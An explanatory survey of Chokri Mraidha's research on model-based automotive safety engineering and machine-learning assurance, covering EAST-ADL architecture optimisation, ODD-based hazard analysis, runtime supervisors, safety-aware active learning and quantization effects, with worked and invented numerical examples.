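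Six of the nine, though not Mraidha, had also written the 2012 MAENAD report, which gives a detailed plan for such an optimiser. The engineer first marks where the EAST-ADL model can vary. A component might be optional, have several versions, or be duplicated. In the report's small example, one component is optional and another has three versions, the last of which can appear one to three times. The first therefore has two options and the second five, which makes ten possible designs. A model with ten independent pairs like this would have ten billion.

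The planned search method was a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of designs over many generations. The program represents each design as a tree of choices. It makes a new design by combining the choices of two existing ones and changing a few at random, so that the search does not get stuck among similar designs. Another program turns the new tree into a complete model, and separate tools calculate its safety, timing and cost. Designs that do well are more likely to contribute to the next generation.

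HiP-HOPS already had an optimiser of this kind, but it could compare designs only on unavailability (the share of time a system is out of service), cost and weight. Adding timing required a connection to other analysis tools. The first prototype in the 2012 plan was to cover only dependability and cost, so the 2013 paper extended the plan by including timing. The 2012 report left open how to keep the error model synchronised with the nominal model when the optimiser swaps components. If the error model did not change too, the optimiser would calculate the safety of the wrong design.

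The optimiser produces a set of designs because the objectives conflict. These made-up brake systems show how:

| Design | Cost | Dangerous failures per hour | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | €100 | 10⁻⁶ | 20 ms |
| Two standard controllers | €180 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 35 ms |
| Two fast controllers | €240 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 22 ms |
| Two older controllers | €200 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 40 ms |

The team can rule out the design with two older controllers, because two standard controllers are cheaper, safer and faster. Each of the remaining three designs is better than each of the others in at least one column, which makes them a Pareto set. If the safety goal is ASIL D and the team adopts the suggested target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, it can also rule out the single controller. The team still has to decide whether responding 13 milliseconds sooner is worth €60 per car.

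A program could make this decision by adding up weighted scores for each objective. The 2012 report gives the example of 40% for safety, 30% for performance and 30% for cost, but warns that a suitable formula can be very difficult to derive. The most important judgement, how much to pay for a safer or faster car, would also depend on weights that few people would examine. A Pareto set leaves that choice visible. Sharvia and colleagues also say that there is often no single optimal design and that the designer has to find a satisfactory balance.

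The search can only combine alternatives that an engineer has put into the model, and a genetic algorithm may miss the best combination. Its results also depend on the failure rates entered. For example, the two controllers in the table might share a power supply that can cause the same dangerous failure at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Both remaining designs would then miss the target by a factor of ten, but the optimiser would still list them as safe if nobody had entered that rate.

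Walker and colleagues tested the 2013 method on an illustrative system with both hardware and software, and they claim only to demonstrate its "potential benefits". The test is good evidence that the parts of the method work together. Showing that the method leads to better cars would require comparing its architectures with those that experienced engineers choose for the same vehicle. The MAENAD evaluation was closer to industrial practice, with three electric-vehicle subsystems as case studies. But Cerchio and colleagues assigned optimisation to the regenerative braking system and the ISO 26262 safety analysis to the propulsion system, so no single case study was due to run from hazard analysis to an optimised architecture.

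In a related paper, *An Integrated Approach for Modeling, Analysis and Optimization of Systems* (2013), Wozniak, Tucci-Piergiovanni, Mraidha and a fourth colleague point out that existing optimisation tools depended heavily on details of the hardware and software platform, which made them hard to use early in a design. Their framework uses UML models and genetic algorithms to compare performance, safety and cost at that stage. Changes are cheaper to make then, but the failure rates and execution times used in the comparison are also least certain.

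Chokri Mraidha's publication list includes a 2015 overview, *Model-Based Analysis and Engineering of Automotive Architectures with EAST-ADL*. It combines the EAST-ADL language, a development method that follows ISO 26262, and the analysis and optimisation tools in one framework. According to the overview, the tools can also automatically find inconsistencies, redundancies and some missing information in a model. Such a check could, for example, find a function that nobody has assigned to a processor.

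## Finding hazards and choosing training data when a component learns

The tools described so far need a failure rate for every part. A learned component, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians, has no single failure rate. It can miss a pedestrian even when nothing has broken, and how often it does so depends on the camera images.

A hypothetical detector misses 1% of objects by day and 10% at night, and 10% of its use is at night. Overall, it misses 1.9% of objects (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). A safety engineer adds a second detector with the same miss rates and joins the two with an AND gate. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object 1.9% × 1.9% = 0.036% of the time. But darkness makes the task harder for both detectors. If their misses are independent only within each lighting condition, both miss 0.01% of objects by day and 1% at night, or 0.109% overall. Assuming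 full independence therefore gives a joint miss rate three times too low, even though each detector's own miss rate is correct.

A fault tree can represent this if the engineer gives day and night separate branches. Knowing which conditions need a branch is harder. Darkness, rain, glare, fog and a dirty lens alone make 32 combinations, and few test sets contain enough images of each.

### Starting from the operating conditions

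One way to look for such conditions is to start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. A shuttle's ODD might be city streets in daylight at up to 30 km/h. In 2022 Ollier, Diana Razafindrabe, Adedjouma, Simos Gerasimou and Mraidha presented *Using Operational Design Domain in Hazard Identification for Automated Systems* at a European conference on dependable computing. Adedjouma, whose course slides cite the paper, explains that the ODD matters for neural networks because a vehicle can meet a practically infinite number of situations, too many for any training set to cover. An ODD defines the whole space of situations without listing them one by one.

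Adedjouma also describes a process for finding unsafe scenarios, but doesn't tie it to one paper. Engineers first specify the ODD with an ontology, a structured vocabulary for things like weather, manoeuvres and human operators. A tool turns the ODD into "logical" scenarios, which contain ranges (a pedestrian steps out 10 to 40 metres ahead), and then into "concrete" ones with exact values. Another tool generates the architecture of the vehicle's software from the system model, and the driving simulator CARLA runs each concrete scenario with that software. The last step extracts accidents and injuries from the simulations and estimates the risk.

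For the detector above, this process would reveal the problem with night driving only if the ODD included darkness and simulated darkness caused the same errors in the network as real darkness does. Adedjouma acknowledges that existing simulators have limited realism. These simulators also tend to model a perception failure as a period when the vehicle detects nothing, which is a poor match for a network that mistakes a red light for a green one.

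Under guidance from the University of York, developers must then show that the vehicle operates safely inside the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then hands over to a driver or reaches a minimum-risk state. If they cannot, they may have to narrow the conditions. Excluding night from the example would cut the joint miss rate to 0.01%, but it would also rule out a tenth of the system's use and require a reliable way to detect dusk.

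Two later papers develop these ideas. The first is *An Ontological Approach for the Dependability Analysis of Automated Systems* (2023), by Ollier, Adedjouma and colleagues, with Mraidha last of the four authors. The second, *Defining operational design domain for autonomous systems*, argues that the concept's focus on cars has limited its use elsewhere, and offers a definition that suits any industry.

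### Supervising the system in operation

A system has to detect the edge of its ODD while it is running. *Skeptical Dynamic Dependability Management for Automated Systems* (2022), by Arnez, Ollier, Mraidha and four others, addresses this problem. CEA List's *A safety supervision environment for autonomous systems* appears to describe the same work. It doesn't name the paper, but its diagrams are by Arnez.

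The supervisor CEA List describes assesses the health of the system and its environment. System health covers the weaknesses of neural networks, such as input that differs greatly from the data used to develop them, while environmental health covers current risks, such as a person nearby. Engineers analyse these risks in advance and write formal safety rules, from which they build a model of safe behaviour. At runtime, the supervisor compares information from the other components with this model, then triggers an action that keeps the system in its current state or returns it to a safe one.

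The CEA List team tested the supervisor on a simulated drone that had to fly through gates without knowing their positions in advance. One network handled perception and another handled control. A third used a depth camera to detect people and estimate their distance.

Both navigation networks used Bayesian deep learning, which treats a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, as uncertain. Several plausible sets of weights give several predictions, and the system should trust them less when they are widely spread. The drone also passes this uncertainty from one network to the next. Suppose the perception network places a gate 5 metres away but could be wrong by 2 metres. A control network that receives only the 5 may produce a confident steering command. If it also receives 3 and 7 metres and the resulting commands differ sharply, the supervisor can treat the command as doubtful.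 Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components*, which Mraidha did not co-author, point out that systems built from several networks typically ignore how uncertainty in one network affects the next.

CEA List does not report how many collisions the supervisor prevented or how often it intervened unnecessarily. Both figures matter because a supervisor that landed the drone at the slightest uncertainty would prevent nearly all collisions but make the drone useless.

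Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), from another group, tie supervision more closely to hazard analysis in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They use hazard analysis and fault trees to identify the operating conditions that matter most, and combine these conditions with the network's own uncertainty at runtime. In the day-and-night example, a supervisor that detects darkness can use the joint miss rate for night, 1%, which is 100 times the rate for day.

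### Asking people about risky data

Supervision limits the harm from a network's errors, and better training could prevent some of those errors. Mraidha's work with Prajit Rajendran on training relies on human judgement, the subject of a 2021 review that Mraidha co-wrote.

The first proposal concerns systems that learn to drive partly by trial and error. *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) starts from recorded driving. A program picks out unusual samples, and a person marks each as correct or erroneous. The correct samples go into the training data, while the erroneous ones are used with a model of how the environment changes to train a predictor of future anomalies.

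When the system later explores on its own, the predictor scores the risk of what it might do next. In one variant, the system picks the least risky action. In another, it follows its own policy and a human can intervene. In a third, control goes to whichever of the two seems less risky at the time. Rajendran and colleagues call this a position paper, and it is best read as a design. The predictor learns from errors in past driving, so it may give a low risk score to a danger unlike those errors. The intervention variant also needs a person who can react in time.

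The second proposal deals with labelling. Self-driving projects can have millions of hours of recordings, far more than people can label. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which images people will label, usually those the network is uncertain about or those unlike the images already in the training set. *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment* (Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues, 2022) adds two further scores and applies them to a network that classifies traffic lights.

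One score is ambiguity, which annotators rate from very low to very high. An image with one light for turning traffic and another for traffic going straight is ambiguous unless the viewer works out which lane the car is in. The other score is criticality. Annotators first judge whether misclassifying the light would have negligible, light, severe or fatal consequences. They then tick any visible factors that could cause the mistake, such as bad weather or an obstructed camera. An expert has given each factor an exposure value, which the annotators cannot see. The formula is:

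criticality = (sum of the exposure values of the factors present) × severity

In the combined selection rule, people label the images with the highest average of uncertainty, novelty, ambiguity and criticality. Rajendran and colleagues give no numerical weights, so the following values are invented. Severity runs from 0 (negligible) to 3 (fatal). Heavy rain has an exposure value of 0.3, snow 0.3 and a partly hidden light 0.4. A fatal case with all three factors would score 3, so dividing by 3 puts criticality on the same 0-to-1 scale as the other scores.

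| Image | Uncertainty | Novelty | Ambiguity | Criticality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny junction, unusual signal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Pedestrian crossing in heavy rain, light partly hidden | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Empty road in snow | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

The criticality of the pedestrian crossing is (0.3 + 0.4) × 3 ÷ 3 = 0.70. If people can label only one image, ranking by uncertainty alone selects the sunny junction, and ranking by novelty alone selects the snowy road. The combined rule selects the crossing, where a mistake could kill someone.

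The rule has weaknesses. An image with no visible cause of error gets a criticality of zero even if a mistake would be fatal, yet neural networks also make mistakes on images that look easy to people. Averaging can also rank a dangerous image too low. An image with maximum criticality, no ambiguity, and 0.2 for both uncertainty and novelty would average 0.35 and rank below all three images in the table. The novelty formula, as printed, averages positive and negative deviations from the training data, so large differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

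"Exposure" here means how likely the network is to make the mistake, whereas in ISO 26262 it means how likely the car is to be in the situation. The criticality score therefore doesn't reflect how often the car drives at night.

People would have to rate an image before the rule could decide whether to show it to them. To avoid this, Rajendran and colleagues propose two small models that learn from earlier ratings to predict ambiguity and severity. When enough predictions differ from people's answers, the models retrain on those cases and on a varied sample of cases they already predict well, so that they don't become less accurate on these.

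They also propose a safety-weighted accuracy, which weights each test image from 1 to 4 according to risk. Suppose eight images have weight 1 and two have weight 4, for a total of 16. A network that gets one low-risk image wrong scores 15/16, or 94%, while a network that gets one high-risk image wrong scores 12/16, or 75%. Ordinary accuracy is 90% for both.

The plan was to compare the combined rule with random selection and with each score alone. The 2022 paper reports no results, so it gives no evidence that the rule produces a safer classifier.

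### Confident mistakes

Uncertainty cannot reveal the errors a network makes with high confidence, which are called "unknown unknowns". *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding them. It flags an image when the network's confidence is high but the image is unlike the training data, which is a reasonable sign that the network may be wrong.

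In this paper's experiment, the team trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs from 15 categories, with labels for up to 4,000 of them. They tested the detector on 759 images from ImageNet-A, a collection chosen to mislead classifiers. In its best result, the detector flagged 122 images and missed the other 84%. Local outlier factor and isolation forest, two standard methods of finding anomalies, flagged 33 and 23 images respectively.

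The lead is also less certain than it looks. Rajendran and colleagues tried nine combinations of thresholds on the same 759 images, and the loosest gave the best result. Looser thresholds always flag at least as many images, and the loosest possible ones would flag nearly everything. We can't tell whether 122 is a good result without knowing how many ordinary images the same thresholds would flag, which the paper doesn't report. Some images in the set also aren't unknown unknowns, because the classifier got about 12% of them right and may have been unsure about some of the others.

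According to *Chokri Mraidha*, another 2023 paper deals with thresholds that adapt as data arrives, an improvement the unknown-unknowns paper had suggested.

### Compressing a network

Drones and cars have limited computing power, so engineers often compress a network before installing it. Quantization compresses a network by storing its numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Bouguerra and colleagues, with Mraidha as fourth of five authors, tested how quantization affects the reliability of models like CLIP, which match images with text. They applied 16 quantization methods to 10 models and ran more than 700,000 evaluations.

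The effects were mixed. Calibration, the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy, improved in nearly 40% of 20,160 runs at 8 bits. Accuracy improved as well in 8.5% of runs. Robustness to artificial noise and blur rose by an average of 8.9% among only those compressed models that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on normal images. Robustness to natural changes, such as sketches in place of photographs, fell slightly.

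Quantization also made models rely more on misleading clues, such as a snowy background when identifying wolves. The relative gap in accuracy between typical and misleading images widened by 2.6 percentage points with a simple method at 8 bits, and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. A method that rotates the data before rounding it avoided any significant increase at 8 and 6 bits, but not at 4.

Bouguerra and colleagues explain these results by noting that rounding removes fine details first and preserves broad shapes. Losing the details helps when they are noise, but hurts when they are needed to distinguish the wolf from the snow.

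*The Rescue Effect* (2026) reports a less favorable result. It measures how far an 8-bit CLIP model departs from the original at each of its 12 layers, over 10,000 images, and finds that beyond a certain depth, further computation makes the model's internal representation of an image worse. The two results are compatible because *The Rescue Effect* covers only one model, which was compressed after training and not retrained. Bouguerra and colleagues also found that compression without retraining usually harms calibration, and that most of the benefit comes from methods that retrain the model. In their data, the retrained models that beat the original tended to be those that differed most from it, so distance from the original is a poor measure of quality for retrained models.

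Compression can change the confidence scores that a runtime supervisor's rules depend on, so engineers should set and test the supervisor's thresholds on the compressed network that will run.

### How this compares with current assurance practice

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a widely known method from the University of York, gives a sense of what is missing. Developers start from the system's hazard analysis and derive safety requirements for the learned component. They then gather evidence about the training data, the training process, independent tests and deployment, and combine it into a structured argument that the component is safe enough for its role.

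Mraidha's papers cover several of these stages. ODD-based hazard identification helps with the starting point, active learning with the data, and the supervisor with deployment. The papers do not include a worked case that connects the stages. For the traffic light classifier, such a case would include a maximum rate of missed red lights at night, derived from the hazard analysis, and a test on new images showing that the classifier stays within it. AMLAS does not specify that rate either, since it leaves developers to justify how much evidence is enough.

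Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and found that tools for tracking model performance and changes in data were the most mature, while automated tools that users can adapt to their own needs were scarce. They also note that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system runs, so monitors have to rely on indirect signs. The CEA List supervisor has the same limitation. It can detect that a network's output is uncertain or its input is unfamiliar, but not that the output is wrong.

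### What the papers suggest about Mraidha's view of AI

Together, the papers support the view that engineers should expect a neural network to make mistakes and design the rest of the system to contain them. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety because some mistakes matter far more than others. The active-learning paper describes safety as "a system-level concept" that cannot be discussed for a single component. People also have an important role because they understand context that the network may lack.

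Several groups of co-authors hold this position, and there is no direct evidence that it grew out of Mraidha's earlier work on real-time systems and cars. The earlier and later work do share some methods, such as rating hazards by severity, and some people, including Espinoza and Terrier.

Mraidha has no known interviews or policy statements on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation, and no title in the publication list mentions alignment or catastrophic risk. The unknown-unknowns paper warns of "catastrophic situations", but the phrase refers to accidents caused by a confident wrong prediction. The paper closest to regulation, judging by title, is a 2024 one on INSAFEDARE, a health project about assessing real and synthetic data to support regulators' decisions.
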